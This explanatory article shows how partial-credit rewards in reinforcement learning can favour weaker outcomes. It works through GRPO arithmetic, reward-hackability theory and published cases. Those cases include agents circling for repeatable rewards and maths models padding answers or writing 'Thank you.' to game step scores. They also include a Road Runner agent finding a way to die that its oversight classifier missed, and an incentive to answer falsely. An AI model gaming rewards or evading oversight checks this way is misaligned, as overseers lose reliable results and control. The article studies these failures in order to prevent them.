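# When partial credit in AI training rewards the weaker outcome

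## What partial credit is and what it means for it to invert an incentive

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called the agent, by scoring its behaviour. A scoring rule assigns a number, called the reward, to what the agent does, and a training algorithm then changes the agent to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers use this method to train robots, game-playing programs and language models that write code. Many of these tasks have a clear point of success, such as winning a game or producing a working program. The simplest scoring rule for such tasks is a binary reward, which gives 1 for success and 0 for everything else. Partial credit, also called a graded reward, gives some reward for completing part of the task or for signs of progress towards completing it.

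Designers use partial credit because an agent that never succeeds learns nothing from a reward given only for success. But partial credit also assigns a value to unfinished work, and that value can be wrong. An incentive inversion occurs when the reward scheme favours an outcome the designer ranks lower over one the designer ranks higher.

### A program that must pass ten tests

Suppose a prompt asks a language model to write a function that converts dates from several formats into one. The designer has ten unit tests, each of which runs the function on an input and compares the output with the right answer. A function that gets some dates wrong is no use to the designer, who wants all ten tests to pass.

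The agent is the language model. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, which here means its probabilities over possible outputs. For example, it might write a correct program on 2% of attempts, a program that fails only on leap years on 30%, and a badly broken program on the rest. An episode is one attempt, from prompt to final score, and the return is the sum of the rewards in it. If the model writes one program and the tests run once, the return is that single reward. If the model can edit its program and run the tests again, rewards may arrive at several steps, and designers usually multiply each one by a discount factor between 0 and 1, called gamma, for every step of delay. If gamma is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 on the first step and 0.81 on the third. Because a policy makes random choices, comparisons between policies use the expected return, which is the average over many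 episodes.

A policy gradient method trains the agent by sampling outputs, raising the probability of those that score above some baseline and lowering that of the rest. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method of this kind, gets its baseline from a second model that learns to predict rewards. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes that second model and, as *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, compares each output with others sampled for the same prompt. Each output gets an "advantage":

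advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ (the standard deviation of the group's rewards + a tiny constant)

The constant only prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes an output more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose the model writes four date functions, which pass 2, 3, 3 and 8 of 10 tests. The obvious form of partial credit is the pass rate, the share of tests that a program passes, and researchers have trained code models on this reward. The four rewards are then 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.23. The advantages are −0.85, −0.43, −0.43 and +1.71, so training pushes the model towards the program that passes 8 tests. Under a binary reward, all four programs score 0, so every advantage is 0.

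### Why designers pay for part of a task

Those four zeros are the reason for using partial credit. When all the programs in a group get the same reward, the rewards give GRPO no direction in which to update the model, however different the programs are. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes one exception, a term in many versions of the algorithm that keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself. That term can still change the model, but it carries no information about the task.

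How often this happens depends on the success rate. If the model writes a fully correct program on 1% of attempts and the algorithm samples eight attempts per prompt, about 92% of groups contain no success (0.99 to the eighth power). At a success rate of 0.1%, the figure is over 99%. The occasional group with a success does produce an update, but *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) points out that the whole update then rests on the one or two attempts that succeeded, and that the signal-to-noise ratio is lowest when pass rates are near zero.

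There is some evidence on how much this hurts performance. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86, across training checkpoints, between the fraction of problems on which every sampled attempt failed and the model's relative performance. It is hard to say how much of that is due to the missing signal, since a weaker model will both fail more problems outright and score worse, whatever the reason for its weakness. The algebra is more reliable evidence than the correlation, since the reward produces no update when the advantage is zero.

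Some methods handle dead groups, in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, without partial credit. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards them, as *NGRPO* (2025) describes. *Rewarding the Unlikely* collects samples with nonzero advantages in a buffer and updates the model only when the buffer is full. Both methods keep dead groups from diluting a batch, but neither provides a training signal from prompts that the model never solves. A designer who wants a signal from those failures has to grade them.

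Even with partial credit, four programs that each pass four tests provide no more signal than four that pass none. GRPO also divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which hides how large the differences were. If three programs pass four tests and one passes five, the one that passes five gets an advantage of +1.73. Under a binary reward, one complete success among three failures also gets +1.73. Within a single group, passing one more test can therefore give a program as large an advantage as solving the task.

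### Inversions in the objective and inversions in training

A reward scheme can favour the weaker outcome in two quite different ways.

An inversion in the objective occurs when the weaker outcome has the higher expected reward, so a perfect optimiser would choose it. Suppose the designer of the date task gives a flat reward of 1 for a complete program and, as a small encouragement, 0.2 per passing test for an incomplete one. An incomplete program then gets 1.2 for passing six tests and 1.8 for passing nine. A model that could write the complete program every time would get more reward by failing one test on purpose. If it learns to do so, the learning algorithm is working correctly, and the mistake is in how the designer set the rewards.

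In an inversion in training, the stronger outcome has the higher expected reward, but the learning process moves the model towards the weaker one. For example, the plain pass rate gives a reward of 1 for passing ten tests and 0.8 for passing eight. Say the model writes the complete program once in a thousand attempts, an eight-test program three times in ten, and otherwise a program that passes two tests. In groups of eight attempts, an eight-test program turns up about 94% of the time and the complete program less than 1% of the time. Almost every update therefore compares eight-test programs with two-test programs and makes the eight-test ones more likely. Eventually the groups contain only eight-test programs, which all get the same reward, so the updates shrink towards zero. The run may well end without the model having learned to write the complete program, even though that program gets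 a higher reward.

The distinction matters most when someone tries to fix the problem. More samples per prompt, a longer run or a better starting model can each fix an inversion in training, because training favors the better outcome once the model produces it often enough. These measures make an inversion in the objective worse, because a more capable model finds the over-rewarded outcome sooner and sticks to it more firmly.

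"Incentive inversion" is a descriptive name, not an established term. Papers usually classify the effect as reward hacking, which means earning high reward through behaviour the reward's designer did not want, or as reward misspecification, which emphasises the designer's error. Reward hacking is a broader category that also includes an agent tampering with the machinery that computes its score. It also fits inversions in training badly, because there the reward ranks the outcomes correctly. The nearest technical term is probably "value inversion", which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses for cases where two ways of valuing policies rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

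Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, whose textbook is a standard introduction to reinforcement learning, warn against rewarding a chess program for subgoals such as capturing the opponent's pieces, since it might learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game. Their rule is that the reward should convey what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. For chess, they consider the natural rewards to be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. If each capture also earned 0.25, a fast checkmate after two captures would earn 1.5, while a lost game with twelve captures would earn 2.

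Taken strictly, that rule forbids most partial credit. But it is easier to follow in chess than with the date function. When a program plays against a copy of itself, a decisive game gives one side a win to learn from, whereas attempts at the date function may never work at all. Sutton and Barto acknowledge that rewards can be too rare and suggest putting the designer's hints elsewhere, for instance in the agent's initial estimates of how good each situation is. Another option is potential-based shaping, which adds a reward equal to the discounted change in a score assigned to each state and leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

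### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, supplied the formal counterpart of an inversion in the objective. They call the designer's real objective the true reward and the reward used in training the proxy. Fix an environment and a set of policies. The true reward and the proxy are hackable if the set contains two policies, A and B, such that

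- the expected true return of A is lower than that of B, and
- the expected proxy return of A is higher than that of B.

If no such pair exists, the two rewards are unhackable, and raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. The proxy may still give equal scores to two policies that the designer would tell apart, because ties do not make the rewards hackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner would prefer the two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another choice that the owner would prefer.

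Counting rooms can also reward the weaker outcome. If the owner values the kitchen at 2 and the other two rooms at 1 and 1.5, a flat payment of 1 per room is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3, the payment is no longer safe, because cleaning the attic and bedroom earns 2 on the proxy and is worth 2.5, while cleaning only the kitchen earns 1 and is worth 3. A pass rate likewise gives every test equal weight.

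How common are unhackable proxies? Over the set of all stochastic policies, meaning all policies that may choose at random, Skalse and colleagues proved that there are no interesting ones. Two rewards are unhackable there only if one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same value, or if they rank all policies identically. (The abstract of the paper mentions only the trivial case, but the theorem allows for both.)

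The date task shows why randomness causes the inversion. Let the true reward be 1 for a complete program and 0 otherwise, and let the proxy be the pass rate. One policy always writes a program that passes seven of the ten tests, so its true return is 0 and its proxy return is 0.7. Another writes the complete program 35% of the time and a program that passes nothing the other 65%, so its true and proxy returns are both 0.35. The designer would prefer the second policy because it sometimes produces a complete program, but the pass rate favours the first. The pass rate still ranks single programs sensibly, since no program with fewer passing tests outscores a complete one. But mixing good and bad outcomes in the right proportion can turn a disagreement about how much better one program is than another into a disagreement about which policy is better.

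The general proof uses the fact that expected return is linear in a policy's visit counts, the discounted expected number of times it takes each action in each state. Two linear functions that are not rescaled copies of each other have contour lines that cross, and wherever there is room to move between those lines, some move raises one function and lowers the other. The argument applies to any set of policies with some volume, so considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not rule out such moves. In the date task, for example, a model that always writes nine-test programs gets within 0.1 of the maximum pass rate but never produces what the designer wanted.

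For finite sets of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues showed that every true reward has some non-trivial proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to it. In a finite environment, this result covers the set of all deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. If the date prompt is the only prompt and the model must commit to a single program, the pass rate is such a proxy. It gives different scores to programs that pass three tests and programs that pass seven, which the true reward treats alike, and it never reverses a comparison that the true reward makes.

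That safety is easily lost, because the theorem shows only that some safe proxy exists, and a given proxy may not be safe. A second prompt with ten tests of its own is enough to show this. A deterministic policy that solves one prompt completely and passes two tests on the other has an average true reward of 0.5 and an average pass rate of 0.6. A deterministic policy that passes seven tests on each prompt has an average true reward of 0 and an average pass rate of 0.7. The pair is inverted again, this time without any randomness.

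*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* made a small correction to the theorem by adding the condition that the visit counts of the policies in the finite set must not all lie on one straight line. This excludes sets of only two policies, which always lie on a line. A proxy that separates two policies either agrees with the designer's preference or reverses it. The paper calls the omission a minor oversight, and the broader conclusion still holds. The paper also derives the result for large policy sets in a new way, from the slopes of the two returns. If some small change to a policy raises one return and lowers the other, the policies before and after the change are an inverted pair.

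### Which inversions the agent can reach

Almost any partial credit is hackable over all policies, so a designer learns little from knowing that a particular scheme is hackable. It is more useful to know which inversions the agent can reach from where it starts, with the training it will get. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition is strict partly because it is symmetric, so it also counts behaviour that scores badly on the proxy but that the designer would welcome. They give the example of an agent solving climate change while learning to wash dishes, which they consider very unlikely.

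The evidence they cite fits this reading. In 2022, Pan and colleagues built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings, and optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of them. The researchers built these proxies to study the problem, so we can't infer much from them about how often it occurs in ordinary practice, but even here, four of the nine settings showed no reward hacking.

One way to get a guarantee is to consider fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a guarantee for just two, the policy that is optimal for the current proxy and a reference policy. Such a guarantee rules out the case where the optimised policy does better than the reference on the proxy but worse on the true reward. It does not cover the intermediate policies that training passes through.

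What an agent can achieve also changes, so an inversion that is out of reach for one model and training budget may be within reach for the next. Skalse and colleagues mention Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot that researchers had studied for years before Zhang and colleagues found a cartwheeling gait in 2021 that beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator.

### What it means to say that an agent prefers something

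Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. If a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the updates strengthen the recognising, grasping and carrying that came before the press. They do not automatically make the robot care about the button. Talk of incentives and preferences can suggest an agent that knows how it is rewarded and works out how to maximise that reward, but Turner argues that this picture is usually wrong.

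Turner argues that although training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward, this does not mean it will produce agents that pursue reward, because it selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that aim at it.

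He also addresses the convergence theorems, which guarantee under certain conditions that a learning algorithm ends up with the optimal policy for its reward. Those conditions require far more exploration than any real agent does, so a large reward in a place the agent never visits has no effect on it. An inversion in training happens for the same reason. The designer offers a reward for the complete program, but it has no effect until the model writes one.

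"The agent prefers eight-test programs" is shorthand for saying that, under this reward, training updates make eight-test programs more likely than complete ones. This can happen even if the model doesn't represent its score, has no view about tests, and isn't clever. In the eight-test example, the inversion came entirely from sampling frequencies and subtraction.

Turner added a note in 2023 restricting his essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which include PPO. He also says that he had not yet tried to analyse what changes when the agent starts out as a pretrained language model, as it does in the date task. An early commenter agreed that learned policies are probably not purely optimisers of anything, but was sceptical of the particular departures from reward-seeking that Turner described, because deep reinforcement learning typically does use gradient descent to find policies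 that achieve a lot of reward. These points don't affect the narrow reading of "prefers", which holds whether or not some agents also come to aim at reward itself.

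## Credit that can be collected more than once

Designers tend to think of partial credit as a reward for getting part of the way to the goal, and expect the agent to earn each reward once. If the reward scheme does not enforce that limit, small rewards collected repeatedly can add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal, in which case a perfect optimiser will never finish the task.

### The arithmetic of a loop

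Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching the exit of a building, which ends the episode. To guide the robot toward the exit, the designer puts a marker on the floor 50 steps away from it and adds a reward of 0.1 each time the robot steps on the marker. The robot has just stepped on the marker. It can now walk to the exit or repeat a five-step circuit that returns it to the marker. The discount factor, gamma (γ), is 0.99.

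Walking to the exit is worth 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. Let L be the value of the circuit. After five steps the robot collects 0.1 and is back where it started, where the circuit is again worth L, so L = 0.99⁵ × (0.1 + L), which gives L of about 1.94.

The same reasoning works for any loop that pays c every k steps and any goal that pays G after n steps:

L = cγᵏ ÷ (1 − γᵏ), and the loop beats the goal when L > γⁿG.

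In the robot's case, any credit above about 0.031 each time is enough. The robot doesn't need to circle forever, either. By the time it collects its eighth credit, at step 40, it has a total of 0.64. That is already more than the exit was worth, and the robot could not have reached the exit by then.

One might hope that the robot would circle for a while and then leave. But if it makes m circuits first, its return is L + γᵐᵏ(γⁿG − L). When the loop is worth more than the goal, the bracket is negative, and every extra circuit shrinks the loss. So the best policy is either to leave at once or to stay for ever. (With a time limit, a late dash for the exit can be optimal, but only if the exit is worth more than the payments the robot would miss on the way.)

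Changing the discount factor γ doesn't help much. Lowering it shrinks the value of the distant exit more than that of the nearby rewards, while raising it increases the total value of looping forever. For a five-step loop and an exit 50 steps away, looping is worth more whenever the reward per loop, c, exceeds x⁹(1 − x), where x is γ⁵. That expression peaks at about 0.039, when γ is about 0.98, so a reward of 0.1 per loop makes looping worth more than exiting at every discount factor below 1.

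Much of the problem arises because finishing ends the episode. An agent that finishes gets the goal reward but gives up all later rewards. If there were a second marker beside the exit, a robot one step from the exit would be choosing between 0.99 for leaving and 1.94 for circling, so it would turn away. To make the robot leave the original marker, the designer would have to set the exit reward above 3.21. If the episode instead continued after the exit, with a similar loop available there, the robot would lose only the ten rewards it missed while walking, which are worth 0.77, and an exit reward of 1.27 would be enough.

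### A bicycle, a boat and a skier

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) describe an early case in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal, and they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles of 20–50 metres, according to their account as quoted in Klassen's (2016) course slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

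If the bicycle rides in a circle 40 metres across, far from the goal, each lap takes it 40 metres closer and then 40 metres further away. With a reward of 0.01 per metre of approach, a lap earns 0.4 for no net progress. Riding straight to a goal a kilometre away earns 10 in total, which the circling bicycle matches after 25 laps. If the agent also lost 0.01 for every metre of retreat, each lap would earn nothing, apart from small differences due to discounting.

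A soccer robot has the same incentive if its designer rewards it for touching the ball. Shooting sends the ball away and interrupts the rewards, but standing over the ball and tapping it does not. If a touch earns 0.1 and a goal earns 1, eleven quick taps earn more than a goal. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces some well-known "bugs" in extra rewards to rewards that are not potential-based, and potential-based shaping fixes them.

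Unlike the bicycle reward, which the designers had added themselves, the faulty reward in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) came with the game. CoastRunners is a boat race in which players score by hitting targets along the route, not by advancing around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race and included the game in an internal benchmark. Its agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

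Human players were presumably trying to win the race, so we can't use the 20% to compare the lagoon with the best possible race. But OpenAI also states that the agent scored higher than it could have by completing the course in the normal way. The inversion is therefore in the objective, and an agent that explored the course more thoroughly would still have had reason to return to the lagoon. OpenAI suggests that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling, but doesn't report trying this.

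An agent can also collect a repeated reward without moving. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents on the Atari game Skiing. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, the aim is to pass through all the gates in the fastest time, with a five-second penalty for each missed gate. The game subtracts reward for elapsed time at every step but gives credit for gates only at the end of the run. Agents trained on this reward did worse than random play, so Delfosse and colleagues added a reward at every step based on the skier's horizontal distance from the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between the flags.

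An agent that stands still in the right place can collect the same reward at every step, so standing still is a loop of one step. These agents used a gamma of 0.99, which makes a reward received at every step forever worth 99 times its size, so even 0.02 per step would be worth nearly 2. It is unclear from the paper whether the game's time penalty still applied in this run. If it did, either the reward for standing still outweighed it, or the agent had not yet learned that moving on would earn more reward.

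The researchers then added a second reward, for downhill speed. Downhill speed summed over a run equals the distance descended, so a skier that can't climb back up can collect this reward only once per metre. The paper's main text defines the flag reward as the change in distance from one step to the next, which differs from the appendix's definition and gives no reward to a skier that stands still. With the corrected rewards and a reduced set of inputs, the agent averaged −6,530, compared with −23,004 for agents without this guidance. This covered about 83% of the gap between random play (−17,098) and the human score (−4,336), although Delfosse and colleagues describe it as reaching human scores.

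Their results for another Atari game, Kangaroo, are harder to classify. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to the top floor to rescue her joey. According to Delfosse and colleagues, punching monkeys earns more points in total than climbing, and agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. The researchers added a reward for moving towards the joey and, unlike the bicycle's designers, penalized moving back. The agents then completed the level, but they also scored more points in the game than the same type of agent without guidance, 4,050 against 2,777. This suggests the unguided agents had partly failed to find a higher-scoring policy, which would be an inversion in training. A standard agent in an older version of the game scored 13,297, so neither figure is close to the highest possible score.

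### Adding up the steps of an answer

A language model solving a maths problem can't repeat itself for ever, because it eventually has to stop writing. But the number of steps in its answer isn't fixed, so if every step can earn credit, the model can earn more by adding steps.

The credit comes from a process reward model, which scores each intermediate step of an answer. Developers often train such a model on examples whose steps people have marked right or wrong. Reinforcement learning then normally adds the scores together. For instance, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) write the objective for step-level rewards as the expected sum over all the steps in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. Steps that look good can then make up for a wrong one, although in mathematics one wrong step usually ruins the answer.

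In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) proposed using the lowest step score instead of the sum. Developers who use a process reward model to choose among finished answers typically judge each answer by its lowest-scoring step, and Cheng and colleagues argued that training should do the same. Their method, PURE, gives the worst step's score as credit to that step and to every step before it, because the earlier steps led up to it. Later steps get no credit, because the answer has already gone wrong by then.

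Suppose two answers have four steps each. The first explains the method well, sets up the right equation, makes an arithmetic error and then draws a conclusion from it. The second is terse but correct, and the process reward model gives it middling scores. Without discounting, the two rules assign credit as follows.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answer: scores** | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.10 |
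| Credit under the sum | 1.10 | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0.10 |
| Credit under the minimum | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| **Correct answer: scores** | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Credit under the sum | 1.05 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Credit under the minimum | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

The credit at step 1 is the value of the whole answer. Under the sum, the wrong answer gets 1.10 and the correct one 1.05, so the objective ranks the wrong answer higher. Under the minimum, they get −0.50 and 0.20. If the wrong answer also opened with another paragraph about the method, scoring 0.80, its sum would rise to 1.90 while its minimum stayed at −0.50. Adding a step can never raise the minimum, so padding can't increase an answer's credit under that rule.

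The sum also distributes credit badly within an answer. Cheng and colleagues show this with a nine-step answer from a training run, in which three thinking steps precede six solution steps. Under the sum, the thinking steps got credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and every solution step got a negative credit. The whole answer scored 2.54 even though four of its steps had negative scores. Training on these credits makes the thinking steps more likely and the solution steps less likely. Under PURE, all nine credits were negative, and the first incorrect step got the lowest.

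PURE needs little new code, because it changes only the rewards and leaves the summing in place. It multiplies each step's score by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

weight of step i = exp(−scoreᵢ ÷ T) ÷ the sum of exp(−scoreⱼ ÷ T) over all steps j

As the temperature T approaches zero, the worst step gets all the weight. At T = 0.1, the setting used in the main experiments, the wrong answer in the table gets a total of about −0.50, almost exactly its minimum. At T = 1 it gets −0.01, because its good steps still offset most of the error. Cheng and colleagues report that 0.1 worked best of three temperatures, but the benchmark scores they list for 0.1 are identical to those of a different reward mix in their main results, so the comparison may contain a mistake.

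### What happened in training

Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models, each with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on about 8,000 maths problems and observed three kinds of reward hacking.

- **Thinking without solving.** Asked to compute the value of a trigonometric expression, a model wrote seven headed steps about which identities to use and never put in the numbers. The researchers attribute this to the sum.
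- **Writing the whole answer as one step.** The software split answers into steps at blank lines, and the model stopped producing blank lines. The cause was a baseline that subtracted an average score for every step and so penalised answers with more steps. Computing the baseline per token, the small unit of text that a language model writes, removed this bias.
- **Writing nothing relevant.** The model replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or left the answer empty. The process reward model reads an answer from left to right and scores each step without knowing what follows, so it gave high scores to these harmless openings.

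With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, and average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell from 39.5% before training to around 30% by step 80. This happened even when a tenth of the problems also had a binary reward for the correct final answer. With the minimum, training remained stable over 200 steps. On one of the benchmarks, it matched the accuracy of training on binary rewards in about 30% as many steps.

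The table below shows average accuracies in percent. The "both" column combines process scores on every problem with a binary reward on a tenth of them.

| Starting model | Before training | Binary reward only | Process scores, minimum rule | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

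These figures come from the best checkpoint saved during each run, so they don't include the damage from later hacking. The 53.3 also depends heavily on one benchmark, AMC23, where the combined method scored 82.5% and binary rewards alone scored 60%. Without AMC23, the combined method's average lead shrinks from 5 points to about 0.6. The minimum rule clearly made the process scores usable for training, but the evidence that they beat a plain binary reward is weaker.

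It is also unclear how much of the sum's collapse came from good steps offsetting bad ones. Sums also grow with the number of steps, which produces larger credits and updates. Training on the mean of the step scores would help separate these explanations, since a mean allows offsetting but does not grow with length. Cheng and colleagues compared only the minimum and the sum.

### What the minimum rule costs

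Taking the minimum makes the whole answer depend on one judgement by the process reward model, and long correct answers are the most likely to be penalised by mistake. If the model wrongly marks down 5% of correct steps, independently, a correct four-step answer has a 19% chance of at least one false alarm and a correct twenty-step answer has a 64% chance. Such mistakes are probably common, because the researchers' own process reward model scored only 57.5 out of 100 on a test of finding the first error in a solution, slightly above the previous best of 56.5.

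The rule also gives no credit for recovering from an error. If a model makes a mistake in step 2, notices it in step 3 and reaches the right answer, step 2 may still be the lowest-scoring step, and the correction then earns nothing. Cheng and colleagues themselves note that backtracking and checking improve reasoning.

The minimum rule no longer rewards padding, but it can reward leaving steps out. Each step is another chance of a low score, so the safest answer is a short one that the process reward model is unlikely to score low. Suppose it gives "Thank you." a score of 0.60. The correct answer in the table still wins under the sum, by 1.05 to 0.60, but loses under the minimum, by 0.20 to 0.60. Cheng and colleagues attribute the empty replies to the way the process reward model reads text, which explains why such a reply gets a high score, while the minimum rule makes that one score enough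 to win.

This failure did eventually appear under the minimum rule. In the run that used only process scores, hacking began at step 270, when the process reward rose while the number of correct answers dropped sharply. The researchers saw the same problem in every experiment that used only process scores, and they consider it inevitable with this kind of process reward model.

To fix this, they added the binary reward on a tenth of the problems, about 800. That kept the main runs stable, but when they doubled the process rewards in a run with this mix, training collapsed at step 365. Just before the collapse, the model began writing long, highly repetitive answers that the answer checker still accepted as correct. Giving those answers a reward of 0 helped little, because the repetition detector compared exact text and the model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms.

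## Partial credit that is sooner or safer than full credit

A reward scheme can favor the weaker outcome even if it gives each credit only once and rewards every better outcome more. The agent chooses between courses of action that differ in how long they take and how often they work, so a small reward that comes soon or is certain can be worth more than a large one that comes late or is uncertain.

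### Credit that arrives sooner

Suppose the model that writes the date function can edit its program and rerun the tests, and that submitting a program ends the episode. After 10 steps it can submit a program that passes six of the ten tests, for a reward of 0.6. The complete program takes 25 steps and earns 1. If gamma is 0.95, the partial program is worth 0.95¹⁰ × 0.6, or 0.36, and the complete one is worth 0.95²⁵, or 0.28. A perfect optimiser therefore submits the partial program. If gamma is 0.99, the values are 0.54 and 0.78, so it submits the complete one.

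With a discount factor of γ, a credit of c after m steps is worth more than a reward of 1 after n steps when c > γⁿ⁻ᵐ. If the partial program earns 0.6 and the complete one takes 15 more steps, the partial program is worth more whenever γ is below about 0.967. Raising γ to 0.99 only moves the problem to longer tasks, because the complete program is still worth less if it takes 51 or more extra steps.

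This inversion depends on the submission ending the episode. If the model could collect 0.6 at step 10 and keep working for the remaining 0.4, finishing would add 0.11 to its return at a gamma of 0.95.

A per-step penalty can have a similar effect without discounting. Designers sometimes subtract reward at every step to discourage unnecessary steps. With a penalty of 0.03 per step, the partial program is worth 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.30 and the complete one 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Failing early can even score higher than succeeding late. On a harder prompt that needs 40 steps, success is worth 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, while giving up after one step is worth −0.03.

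### An agent that died to repeat a level

In the Atari game Road Runner, a cartoon bird flees a coyote and earns points for eating birdseed and for knocking the coyote out. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that learned to die at a precise moment on Level 1, an exploit credited to earlier work. Dying made the agent repeat part of Level 1, where it earned more points than on Level 2 because Level 2 takes a long time to master.

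Saunders and colleagues call the exploit a local optimum, which suggests that the weaker outcome earned the agent more during training. A skilled player would score more by moving on, but the agent was poor at Level 2, and dying kept it from practising there. Discounting may also have contributed, because the agent's discount factor (gamma) of 0.99 reduced points 500 steps away to 0.7% of their face value. The paper doesn't separate the two effects.

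To prevent the deaths, the researchers had a person watch the agent for 4.5 hours and override any action that was about to get it killed. A classifier trained to imitate those decisions then took over. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to get killed in a way the classifier didn't block, by running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. After the researchers corrected mistakes in the classifier's training labels and retrained it, the death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 without any oversight.

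They also trained an agent with a penalty for dying that exceeded all the reward it could collect in an episode, so the objective could no longer favor dying over surviving. The agent died much less often than one trained without oversight, but its death rate did not seem to be falling toward zero, and at unpredictable times it got stuck in a policy of dying quickly.

### Credit that is safer

Risk can favor the weaker outcome even when both options take the same time. A guaranteed partial credit of c has a higher expected reward than an attempt that earns 1 with probability p, and 0 otherwise, whenever c exceeds p. An agent can therefore prefer the partial credit without disliking risk. Delay raises the probability of success that the attempt needs. With a credit of 0.6, a gamma of 0.99 and an attempt that takes 15 steps longer, p must exceed about 0.70 for the attempt to have the higher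 expected reward.

If a failed attempt earns f instead of 0, the attempt is worth p + (1 − p)f, and it beats the safe credit when

p > (c − f) ÷ (1 − f).

The lower the reward for failure, the more likely success must be before a risk is worth taking, so a large crash penalty can make a driving agent too cautious.

In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) wanted to train a code model on programming problems it almost never solved. About a quarter of the failures in their benchmark were programs that printed nothing, so they gave credit in stages.

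| What the program does | Credit |
|---|---|
| Has a syntax error | 0 |
| Parses, but crashes | 0.2 |
| Runs, but prints nothing | 0.4 |
| Prints anything | 0.6 |
| Passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4 × k/T |

A complete program earns 1, so the scale ranks the outcomes correctly. But a trivial program that prints a zero earns at least 0.6 every time. An ambitious program that solves the task with probability p and otherwise crashes has an expected reward of p + 0.2(1 − p), which exceeds 0.6 only if p exceeds one half. This follows from the reward values alone, and Sijwali and Saha do not report a model that learned to play safe this way.

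Most ambitious programs can also give a wrong answer, which still earns 0.6, so an attempt scores below the trivial printing program only if it crashes or has a syntax error. Leaving aside partly passed tests, an attempt beats the trivial program on average when its chance of success exceeds its chance of crashing plus 1.5 times its chance of a syntax error. A program with a 10% chance of success, a 15% chance of crashing and a 75% chance of a wrong answer averages 0.58, less than the trivial program's 0.6. On hard problems, where success is rare, even a modest risk of crashing therefore favours the trivial program.

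We can't tell from the pilot study whether this happened, because it tested only 20 prompts per model and the best version passed at least one test on only one of them. The reported rewards also don't match the scale. The total reward is 0.6 times the credit above, plus 0.4 for code without security warnings. The best version wrote valid syntax on 60% of prompts and had no warnings, so its mean reward should have been at least 0.47, but the paper reports 0.41. The evaluation probably used a different formula.

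### How well the rule predicts training

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested the comparison of c with p in actual GRPO runs. In one task, a model judges whether a Python function is correct. The answer "correct" always earns c, even when the function has a bug. The answer "buggy" earns 1 if the model supplies an input on which the function fails, and 0 otherwise. (Their rewards use other units, but only the ratio matters.) When the function is buggy, the false answer is therefore safe and the true one is risky. They note that comparing c with p is Chow's 1970 rule for when to answer or abstain, with the roles reversed.

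The experiment had seven versions, using two code models, four variants of a logic task and a set of grade-school maths problems on which the model could say "I don't know". No run that started with p above c ended in collapse, defined as giving the risky answer on at most 20% of the items where it is right.

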